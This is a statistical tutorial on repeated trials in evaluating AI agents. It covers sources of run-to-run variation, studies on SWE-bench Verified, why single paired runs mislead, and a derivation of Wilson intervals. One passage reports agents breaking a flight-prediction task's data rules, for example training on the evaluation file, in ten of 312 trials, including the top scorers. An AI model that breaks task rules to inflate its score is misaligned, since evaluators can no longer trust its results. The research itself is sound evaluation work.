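# Repeated trials in the evaluation of AI agents: Wilson intervals, unstable outcomes and the limits of a single paired run

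## Why the same agent gives different results on the same task

An AI agent is a language model combined with a harness, a program that gives the model tools and carries out its steps in an environment such as a source code folder or a web browser. Developers and safety testers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and checking the results. The same agent can solve a task once and fail it an hour later with nothing changed, so careful evaluators run each task several times and report a success rate with a confidence interval, a range of rates that fit the results reasonably well. How many repeats they need, and how much they can trust a result without repeats, depend on the sources and size of the variation.

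SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real software issues. One task involves Django, a Python library for building websites, which has a class named Paginator that splits a long list into pages. The task is to let programmers loop over the pages directly, the way Python loops over a list. The agent receives the code and the text of the request, then edits the code. The edit counts as successful if it passes automated unit tests.

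A trial is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the test results. A condition is everything the tester holds fixed (the model, the prompt, the harness, any safeguard). A cell is a set of trials of one task under one condition, such as ten attempts at the Paginator task. A sweep is one attempt at each of the 500 tasks, which many papers call a run.

### A trial as a draw

In the usual model, each trial of a cell (one task under one condition) is the toss of a biased coin. The result X is 1 (success) with probability p and 0 (failure) with probability 1 − p. This is a Bernoulli distribution, with mean p and variance p(1 − p). The probability p is a property of the cell, and nobody observes it directly, because a single trial yields only a 0 or a 1, even when p is 0.7.

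Seven successes in ten trials give an estimate of about 0.7 for the success probability p, but a cell with p = 0.5 produces exactly seven successes 12% of the time, and a cell with p = 0.85 does so 13% of the time. Two trials of the same cell disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 0.42 at p = 0.7 and peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5. Even an agent with p = 0.95 gives different results in about one pair of trials out of ten.

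An agent's result can be modelled as a coin toss even though computers are deterministic. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variability in agents, gives the standard explanation. Before the starting state of the random-number generator is fixed, a model's output is a draw from a distribution. Once the random state, weights, input and numerical environment are all fixed, they determine the output. The coin therefore represents whatever the test condition leaves open, so two testers who leave different things open are estimating different values of p.

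### Sampling, tools and graders

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities: token i gets exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. The program then uses a pseudo-random number to pick a token according to these probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At temperature 0 it always picks the token with the highest score.

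A different word in a chatbot's reply often makes no difference, but in an agent's output it can change what the agent does. The harness parses the output into a tool call, the environment returns a result, and that result becomes part of the input for the next step. A slightly different search command can return a different list of files, and the model then works from different information for the rest of the run.

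The environment also adds variation. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a random seed cannot keep a web page or database row unchanged or prevent a timeout. The harness may retry after a slow reply in one trial and not in the next, and the test machine's memory and time limits can also change scores. Testers can make trials more repeatable by replacing live services with snapshots or recorded replies, but this leaves out variation that the agent's users will encounter.

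The last source of variation is the grader. A unit test that depends on timing can pass an edit on one run and fail the same edit on another, and a language model that grades written answers can vary because it samples its tokens. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p, and the grader rejects a correct result with probability b and accepts a wrong one with probability a. Over many trials, the recorded success rate tends towards p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. With p = 0.6, b = 0.05 and a = 0.02, this is 0.578. Each recorded result is still random, but its probability of being a pass is 0.578 instead of 0.6, and running more trials won't correct that difference.

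### Why temperature 0 does not settle it

Testers who want repeatable results often set the temperature to 0, but outputs vary even then. Some models no longer allow this setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets the temperature can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company launched in October 2026.

The root cause of these differences is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, and 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. A language model performs many additions for every token, and when two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a difference in rounding can change which one ranks higher. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) reduces the problem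 by storing weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

Horace He argued in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that the order of the additions changes between identical requests mainly because of batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor) split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server's output is fixed given everything it receives, but each user sees only one request and has no control over the rest. Another common explanation is that the many cores in parallel hardware finish in an unpredictable order, but multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor gives identical bits every time.

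Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. Deterministic inference was slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions.

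Within the month, SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, had a deterministic mode built on these kernels (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). vLLM, a similar program, also has a deterministic mode, but users have to switch it on, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still labelled it a beta feature in late 2026.

Deterministic inference was slow at first, which held back its adoption. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput when a single request that required determinism forced its whole batch through slower kernels. Newer designs slow inference much less. *CoRun* (2026) raises throughput by 15 to 324% over batch-invariant inference. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal latency per output token, compared with up to 10.3 times for existing deterministic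 modes. It also reports that, in SGLang's default mode, changing only the load on the server changed the answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

Deterministic modes don't cover every model and setting, and batching is only one of the things a server varies. It also splits long prompts into pieces and reuses stored work from earlier requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines the effect of this reuse with every request sent alone, to rule out batching. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against all these variations, comparing the raw token scores bit for bit. Three of the four configurations matched throughout on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four showed mismatches in every kind of test on Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch in the scores need not change any tokens. vLLM's list of validated models includes Gemma 2 but not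 Gemma 3, so its mismatches, at least, look more like a limit of coverage than a fault.

Deterministic inference is thus a viable and improving option for testers who run open-weight models on their own machines, while those who use a hosted service depend on what the provider offers. Even on a perfect server, determinism as Qin and colleagues define it guarantees the same output only for the same prompt and the same random state. An agent's second prompt contains the tool's output from its first action. If a test suite prints "finished in 0.41 s" in one trial and "finished in 0.43 s" in the other, the prompts differ and the guarantee no longer applies.

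If a tester also freezes the tools and the grader, the setup will replay one trial exactly. This is very useful for finding out why the trial failed, but a thousand identical replays give no more information about p than the first, because they all repeat the same draw.

### Sixty thousand trials on one benchmark

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary in practice on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training on coding tasks) and the much larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one the model's developers recommend. They ran each of the twelve resulting settings ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trials.

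The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved across the ten sweeps in each setting, with the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model and temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
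| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

In each setting, the best and worst of the ten sweeps differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. A team that ran two versions of an agent for one sweep each could easily see a gain of two or three points even if neither version was better. The paper also calculates how many sweeps a comparison needs.

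The abstract makes a slightly stronger claim than the table supports. It reports standard deviations above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", but this is true of only three of the six settings at that temperature. Across all twelve settings, the standard deviations range from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The authors also remark that the spread never shrinks at temperature 0 and sometimes grows. The spread certainly persists at temperature 0, but I would not read much into the growth, because a standard deviation from ten sweeps is itself uncertain by roughly a quarter of its value.

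Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trials on the same task and recorded the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 1.0 and token 32 at temperature 0. These positions fall within the first 1% of a trial's full record, so temperature 0 delays the difference by a few dozen tokens, and nearly all of the work still happens after the trials diverge.

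In the Paginator task, two trials of Qwen3-32B in nano-agent at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first trial then searched one file, on the assumption that the class was there, and the second searched the whole directory. The assumption was correct, but the first trial inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the tests failed. The second looked at more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

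The two records aren't enough to establish that token 94 decided the outcome, because thousands of later tokens also differed, and a trial that began with the narrow search might still have put the method in the right place. Testing this would require restarting many trials from each of the two openings and comparing the success rates. Trials that split early can also end with the same result. The paper's figures for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 imply that five trials of the same task all failed on 47.1% of tasks, all succeeded on 15.5%, and had mixed results on 37.4%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the mixed share was 27.1%. So on most tasks the agents took different routes to the same result, and the randomness in the final score comes from a minority of tasks where p is well away from both 0 and 1.

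### Chance within a condition and changes of condition

All the variation described so far occurs under a fixed condition. Changing the prompt wording, the model version or the harness may change p itself. More trials average out chance variation within a condition, but they don't remove a difference between two conditions that the tester has mistaken for one.

Setting the temperature to 0 can change an agent's success rate, though testers tend to think of it as only removing noise. In the table above, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solves 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. With standard deviations of 1.0, this 11-point gap is far too large to be chance, and the results at temperature 0 are no less noisy. Devstral-2 in the same harness shows no clear difference (63.5% against 63.8%), so the effect has to be measured for each model.

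Other changes are easy to miss. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort, a setting for how much the model reasons, but its successor defaults to medium, as Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains. A tester who changes only the model name, without setting effort, therefore changes the effort level too. The inference backend, the program that serves the model, can also matter. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the backend shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. If a provider makes a change like this partway through a set of trials, the trials no longer share one success probability p, and the observed success rate is a blend of two.

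A short identity separates the two kinds of variation. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, use it to study agents that play repeated games, but it holds for any two independent draws with success probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability that their results differ is

p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ = (p₂ − p₁)² + p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

The squared term comes from the change of condition, and the other two from chance within each condition. If a new prompt raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, a large improvement by the standards of the field, the results of one trial under each prompt differ with probability 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.50. If the new prompt had no effect and p stayed at 0.5, the probability would also be 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

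## What a single paired run can and cannot show

Developers often test a change to an agent's prompt with a paired run, in which the agent attempts the same task once with the old prompt (the baseline) and once with the new one (the treatment). If the baseline fails and the treatment succeeds, the new prompt appears to be the reason.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compares agents with and without a skill, a stored form of experience from earlier tasks. It takes one trial from each cell, by default the first in a fixed order, and uses the pairs to support claims, for example that a skill fixed setup failures. The fixed order makes the choice of trial reproducible, but each side of the comparison is still a single draw.

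### The four possible results

Let p₁ be the baseline's success rate on the task and p₂ the treatment's. If the two trials are independent, both succeed with probability p₁p₂ and both fail with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The probability that only the treatment succeeds is then (1 − p₁)p₂, and the probability that only the baseline succeeds is p₁(1 − p₂).

| Success rates (baseline, treatment) | Both succeed | Only treatment | Only baseline | Both fail |
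|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5, 0.7 | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% |

In the top three rows the change has no effect, yet half of the disagreements between the two trials look like improvements. In the fourth row the change is a large improvement, but the changed version does better in only 35% of pairs, worse in 15% and the same in 50%. A developer who kept a new prompt only when it did better in a single pair would reject this one about two times in three.

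A likelihood ratio measures how far a result should shift someone's opinion. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A favourable pair has probability 0.35 if the change raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, and 0.25 if p stays at 0.5, so the ratio is 1.4. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now think there is a 58% chance that the change raised p. A pair in which both trials succeed also has a ratio of 1.4, because the baseline's success rate is 0.5 under both hypotheses and its result doesn't help to choose between them.

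Larger effects don't raise the ratio much. A change that lifts p from 0.1 to 0.9 makes a favourable pair 81% likely, 3.2 times as likely as if p stays at 0.5. Even a change from certain failure to certain success gives a ratio of only 4, which is the maximum for a single pair when the competing hypothesis is that p is 0.5 under both conditions.

Agents do not have an even chance of passing most tasks, so two identical trials of a typical task disagree less than half the time. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, includes two identical sweeps of 278 tasks with GPT-5 mini. The pass rate was 52.5% both times, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed result, 24 from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in 80 simulated worlds, DeepSeek's second and third attempts differed from its first on 12 and 10 worlds,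 and Gemini's on 9 and 6.

These rates apply to a task that the tester picks before seeing any results. A task the tester picks because its two trials differed is more likely than others to be unstable. If the second ComponentBench sweep had used a new prompt that had no effect, a search for tasks the prompt "fixed" would still have found 24. If the prompt had actually repaired ten other tasks, the search would have found 34, and one pair of trials per task would not show which ten it had repaired.

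### What pairing removes

Pairing removes the variance that comes from testing the baseline and the treatment on tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy, with a success probability of 0.9, half are hard, with a success probability of 0.1, and the change under test has no effect. If the baseline and the treatment each get their own random task, the difference between their results (1 for success, 0 for failure) has a variance of 0.50. If both get the same random task, the variance falls to 0.18.

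*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the general formula for the variance of a difference, which is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Across many tasks, two agents tend to succeed on the same easy ones and fail on the same hard ones, so the covariance is positive and pairing reduces the variance of the difference between them.

The remaining 0.18 comes from the randomness of the trials, 0.09 from each. A single fixed task has no variation in difficulty for pairing to remove, and two independent trials on it have a covariance of zero. If the probability of success rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the difference between the two outcomes has an expected value of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Only more trials reduce that noise, either repeats of the same task or single pairs on many tasks. A later section analyses single pairs on many tasks with McNemar's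 test.

The tester also has to make sure that both trials use the same task. Jarmak reviewed one of their own designs and found that one condition transformed the source code before the agent saw it and the other did not. The task had the same name in both conditions, but the agents would have worked on different code, so Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid.

### Why a shared seed helps only at the start

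Simulation researchers have long reduced the remaining noise by giving both conditions the same random numbers. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes how to do this with a language model. At each step, a request with a seed draws one random number per token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and emits the token with the largest result. Two requests with the same seed get the same numbers at every step, even if their prompts differ, and each answer taken alone still follows the model's distribution.

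*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) finds that, on benchmark questions, sharing the source of randomness between models can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them reliably.

An agent's trial is much longer, and the earlier measurements on SWE-bench Verified showed that two trials usually diverge within the first 1% of their length. After that, the shared numbers no longer apply to the same decisions. At token 500, one trial may be choosing a search term while the other is writing a line of code, and a number that makes a good search more likely in one has no systematic effect on the quality of the edit in the other. As this link weakens, the covariance shrinks towards zero and the noise returns to its full size.

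Other simulations have the same difficulty. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) discusses epidemic models, where preventing one infection shifts every later draw from a shared stream, so the same number is used for a different event. It proposes computing each random number from the identity of the event it is used for.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, applies this to the training of an agent that uses tools. The simulator injects faults, such as a failed call or an outdated reply, and determines each one by the tool, the resource and how many times the call has been made. Two trials therefore get the same draw on, say, their third identical call, even if they reached it by different routes. Sakib splits the variance of a trial's score into a part E, which the schedule of faults explains, and a remainder M, which includes the model's own sampling. The difference between two trials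 of the same agent has variance 2(E + M) with separate schedules and 2M with a shared one, because the model still samples its tokens independently in each trial. If E makes up 30% of the total, sharing the schedule improves precision as much as running about 1.4 times as many trials.

Testers who use a hosted model can often match only the environment's randomness across paired runs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used matched seeds for the incidents and market noise in a simulation, but warns that these seeds don't control sampling on the provider's server, even at temperature 0.

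### Single trials compared with larger samples

The probabilities above assume known success rates. Measuring how often small comparisons go wrong in practice requires running the same agents many times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) does this on one machine-learning task. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it edits the training code to improve the predictions. The researchers then score the finished program on a million flights the agent never saw. The score is the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scores 0.7148.

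Researchers combined three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times. After they excluded trials that broke the task's data rules, the agents' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while the median agent's trials had a standard deviation of 0.0107. The choice of agent thus affected the score less than chance variation between trials did. The researchers then compared harnesses on the same model by averaging three trials of each. Across all possible draws of three trials, the weaker harness scored higher 28 to 44% of the time.

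A planned upgrade from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 had a clearer effect, raising the average score across the three harnesses by 0.0091 (95% interval 0.0066 to 0.0115). With about 150 trials of each model, a gap this large would very rarely arise by chance. Yet the smaller model scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single trials (15% with pi, 33% with Hermes and 35% with OpenCode).

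A normal approximation gives nearly the same figure. The average gain is 0.87 times the standard deviation of a single trial, and the difference between two independent trials has a standard deviation √2 times as large. The gain is therefore 0.62 standard deviations of the difference, which gives a 27% chance that the difference is negative. The researchers approximate the number of trials needed per condition as 16 times the squared standard deviation divided by the squared gap. This gives about 21 trials for the upgrade and 39 to 113 for the widest gaps between harnesses on the two GLM models.

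These results come from one task, and the two models ran on consecutive days through a hosted service that could have changed in between. A smaller comparison with both models on the same day found a similar gain of 0.0075. The gain also depends on the test data. On flights from the following year, it was only 0.44 standard deviations, and by the same calculation a single pair would favour the smaller model about 38% of the time.

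Scores can vary much more on long office tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate business software through a web browser. In one task, the agent must approve an employee's expense claim in a personnel system, enter the bill and the payment in an accounting program, and log the finished job in a customer database. The score is the weighted share of checks that the final records pass. Three models attempted this task three times each, and the researchers reset the software to the same state before every trial.

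| Trial | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

There are nine ways to pair one Qwen trial with one Gemini trial. Qwen leads in five, Gemini leads in one, and three are ties. A tester who happened to draw the third trial of each would have reported a 60-point lead for Gemini.

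Shi and colleagues suggest that Doubao's identical scores point to a deterministic failure. That may be right, but Gemini had the same record after two trials. Even if Doubao had a one in three chance of doing better on each attempt, it would score low three times in a row 30% of the time. The researchers also picked this task, and another on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679, to illustrate how much scores vary, so the two cases show that such swings happen but not how common they are. Over the whole benchmark, the best of three trials scored about 8 points higher than a single trial for the four models they tested repeatedly.

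In a single run of five coding tasks, Jarmak found that one configuration beat the baseline by 0.054 overall and by 0.300 on one task. If the overall lead is a plain average, that task alone contributed 0.060, and the other four together slightly favored the baseline. Jarmak then ran every task three times under each configuration, and the lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. On the task with the 0.300 gap, both configurations scored 0.800 in every repeat. The original gap had come from one unusually low baseline score.

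The matching scores of 0.800 don't mean that the agent worked the same way each time. As Jarmak points out, a fixed set of tests gives many different solutions the same score. Three repeats also don't show how often the low baseline score would recur.

### What one trial does establish

A single run can show that something is possible, and so disprove a claim that it never happens. If an agent solves a task once, it can solve that task under that condition. If an agent with a new safeguard deletes a customer's files once, the safeguard does not always prevent this, and that may be reason enough for a safety team to delay a release before anyone has estimated a rate. "One run proves nothing" is therefore false as a general statement, though it is a useful warning to someone about to announce an improvement.

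In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight task, the rules forbade agents to train on the labelled evaluation file or to compute features from the batch of flights they were scoring. Agents broke one of these rules in ten of the 312 trials, including the seven with the highest scores. Any one of those ten trials proves that an agent can break the rules without a user pressing it for a better score. But a team that ran only one trial would have had about a 97% chance of seeing no violation. Only repeated trials could show that the number of violations differed between agents, from none in 52 trials to five in 52.

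The evidence that something happened in a trial comes more from the trial's record than from its score. If a grader accepts 2% of wrong results, an agent that can never solve the task will still get a recorded pass in one trial out of fifty on average. The researchers established the violations by tracing the data through each delivered program and reading every suspicious case, since a high score alone would not have proved them.

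One trial can also support a claim about the program the agent wrote. Testing on a million flights measures a finished program's AUC to within about 0.0005, so a program that scores 0.74 is better on those flights than the original at 0.7148, even if the agent was lucky to write it. A team that only needs one good program can run a few trials, reject any that break the rules and keep the best. With three attempts, this policy raised the median score by 0.0081, though the same three attempts would be poor evidence about which agent to buy.

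A single trial gives a poor estimate of an agent's success rate, p. An agent with p = 0.9 is only 1.8 times as likely to succeed in one trial as an agent with p = 0.5, and after one success in one trial, the 95% Wilson interval, which the next section derives, runs from 21% to 100%. A pair in which only the treatment succeeds proves that the baseline can fail and the treatment can succeed, but both can be true when their success rates are equal.

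### Mechanisms that a tester can check directly

The best objection to all this comes from engineering practice. If a harness has the wrong password for a database, every task that needs the database fails. If the developer corrects the password and the agent then succeeds in a single run, nobody would ask for fifty more trials before accepting that the correction worked.

The calculation gives the same result, because the developer knows more than the two outcomes. The limit of 4 on the likelihood ratio came from comparing the change with a task that succeeds half the time anyway, which the developer can rule out here. Suppose the baseline succeeds in at most 2% of trials, perhaps when the agent guesses the answer. If the correction has no effect, a favourable pair has probability 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. If it raises the success rate to 0.9, the probability is 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88.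 That is 45 times as large, almost entirely because the developer knows why the baseline fails.

Logs can supply this knowledge, because one trial may exercise a mechanism hundreds of times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed that the same job, run on DeepSeek V4 Flash at list prices, cost $0.08 per trial with the harness pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. With prompt caching, model providers store parts of a prompt and charge less when a later request reuses them. In three trials, pi got 97 to 98% of its input from this cache and Claude Code got 2 to 11%.

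The researchers then examined each of Claude Code's requests. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, none of 338 requests took more than half its prompt from the cache. On the newer V4.1 Flash, 296 of 303 did. Requests within a trial are not independent, but chance cannot plausibly explain a difference between zero and 98%. Even one trial's log would have been strong evidence that caching was failing in that trial.

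The log doesn't show what caused the failure. Another researcher had traced a similar case to the way a gateway translated Claude Code's requests, but here the same route worked for other models, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not test possible causes. Cost also varies between identical trials. Three with the harness Hermes cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

A direct check also shows only whether the checked mechanism works. The log can confirm that the corrected password now opens the database, but the developer would need repeated trials to find out whether the agent then finishes 60% of its tasks or 80%, because that depends on everything else it does. Very large effects on a whole benchmark are a partial exception. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that one sweep per agent may be enough to detect a gain of ten percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, but each sweep contains 500 trials.

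## The Wilson score interval

If an agent fails the Paginator task in all five attempts, its observed success rate is 0%. But an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would also fail all five attempts about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A confidence interval should reflect this uncertainty. The formula in most textbooks doesn't do so here, and the Wilson interval is the most common alternative.

### The textbook interval

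Let X be the number of successes in n independent trials of a cell, and let p̂ = X/n be the observed share. One trial has variance p(1 − p), so the standard error of p̂ (the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions) is √(p(1 − p)/n). By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results follow a roughly normal distribution, so p̂ falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The tester doesn't know p, so the textbook puts p̂ in its place:

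p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. For three successes in five trials, it runs from 0.17 to 1.03, although a success rate cannot exceed 1. For no successes in five, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. This implies certainty about the success rate after only five trials, and a single trial would also give an interval of zero width.

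Textbooks usually advise using the Wald interval only for large samples, or for values of p that aren't close to 0 or 1. Brown, Cai and DasGupta tested this advice in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) by calculating the interval's coverage, the share of repetitions in which it contains the true p. At p = 0.5, where the formula should work best, a 95% Wald interval has 95.1% coverage with 17 trials but only 91.9% with 40. At p = 0.005, the coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592.

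The last drop occurs because the upper Wald limit after exactly one success is about 2.96/n. That is just above 0.005 with 591 trials and just below it with 592, so at 592 the interval excludes 0.005 for every sample with a single success, about 15% of all samples. A tester cannot tell whether a given n gives good coverage, because that depends on the unknown p.

### Inverting a test

The Wald formula is flawed because it computes the standard error as if p were equal to p̂. Five failures give p̂ = 0, so the computed standard error is also 0. But the tester wants to know which other values of p could have produced five failures, and all of those values give a standard error above 0.

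Each candidate value of p can be tested separately. If p were 0.3, the standard error for five trials would be √(0.3 × 0.7/5) = 0.205. The observed proportion of 0 would then lie 1.46 standard errors below p, within the limit of 1.96. If p were 0.5, the standard error would be 0.224 and the observed proportion would lie 2.24 standard errors below p, beyond the limit. The test therefore rejects 0.5 at the 5% significance level, but not 0.3. This is a score test, which calculates the standard error from the hypothesised p.

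Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, appears to have been the first to build an interval for a success rate by keeping every value of p that the score test does not reject. If a test wrongly rejects the true value 5% of the time, the set of values it does not reject contains the true value the other 95% of the time; the textbook chapter *Confidence Intervals* gives this argument for tests in general. The score test uses a normal approximation, so for small n its error rate is only roughly 5%, and the coverage of Wilson's interval is only roughly 95%.

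Nobody has to try the candidates one by one, because the condition for keeping p is a quadratic inequality:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n.

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of p gives

(1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² ≤ 0.

The coefficient of p² is positive, so the inequality holds between the two roots. In the usual formula for those roots, the part under the square root simplifies to 4z²(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²)), and the limits are

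[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With counts in place of shares, the same limits are easier to compute by hand:

[X + z²/2 ± z√(X(n − X)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

For seven successes in ten trials, z²/2 is 1.92 and n + z² is 13.84. The centre is (7 + 1.92)/13.84 = 0.644. The square root is √(2.1 + 0.96) = 1.749, which gives a half-width of 1.96 × 1.749/13.84 = 0.248. The interval runs from 0.40 to 0.89.

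| Successes / trials | Centre | Half-width | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0.603 | 0.397 | 0.21 to 1 |
| 0 / 5 | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0 to 0.43 |
| 3 / 5 | 0.557 | 0.326 | 0.23 to 0.88 |
| 7 / 10 | 0.644 | 0.248 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 10 / 10 | 0.861 | 0.139 | 0.72 to 1 |
| 0 / 100 | 0.0185 | 0.0185 | 0 to 0.037 |

The limits always lie between 0 and 1, and the interval's width is never zero. Even ten successes out of ten, which many developers would call a solved task, are compatible with an agent that fails one time in four.

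### The pull towards one half

A Wilson interval is not centred on the observed share. Its centre is a weighted average,

p̂ × n/(n + z²) + ½ × z²/(n + z²),

as Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, write it. With five trials, the observed share gets 57% of the weight and one half gets 43%. With ten trials the weight on the observed share is 72%, and with a hundred it is 96%. At 95% confidence, z²/2 is close to 2, so the centre is nearly what the tester would get by adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data.

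The pull toward one half arises because p(1 − p) is largest there. The derivation does not assume that agents tend to succeed about half the time. Results vary more when p is near the middle, so the test rejects candidates on that side less readily. After seven successes in ten, the interval reaches 0.30 below the observed share and only 0.19 above it. The test rejects a candidate of 0.95 because an agent with that success rate would score seven or fewer only about 1% of the time. The Wald interval, which runs from 0.42 to 0.98, includes it.

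### When an unsafe act never happens

Safety testers often count something they hope not to see, such as an agent deleting files outside its working folder. Here the "successes" in the formula are unsafe acts, and the usual result is X = 0. With p̂ = 0, the condition for keeping p becomes p² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p gives np ≤ z²(1 − p), and so

p ≤ z²/(n + z²).

A second method needs no normal approximation. If an act has probability p, the probability that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the p at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation known as the rule of three.

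| Trials without an unsafe act | Wilson upper limit | Rule of three | Exact one-sided bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.26% | 1.00% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 0.30% | 0.30% |

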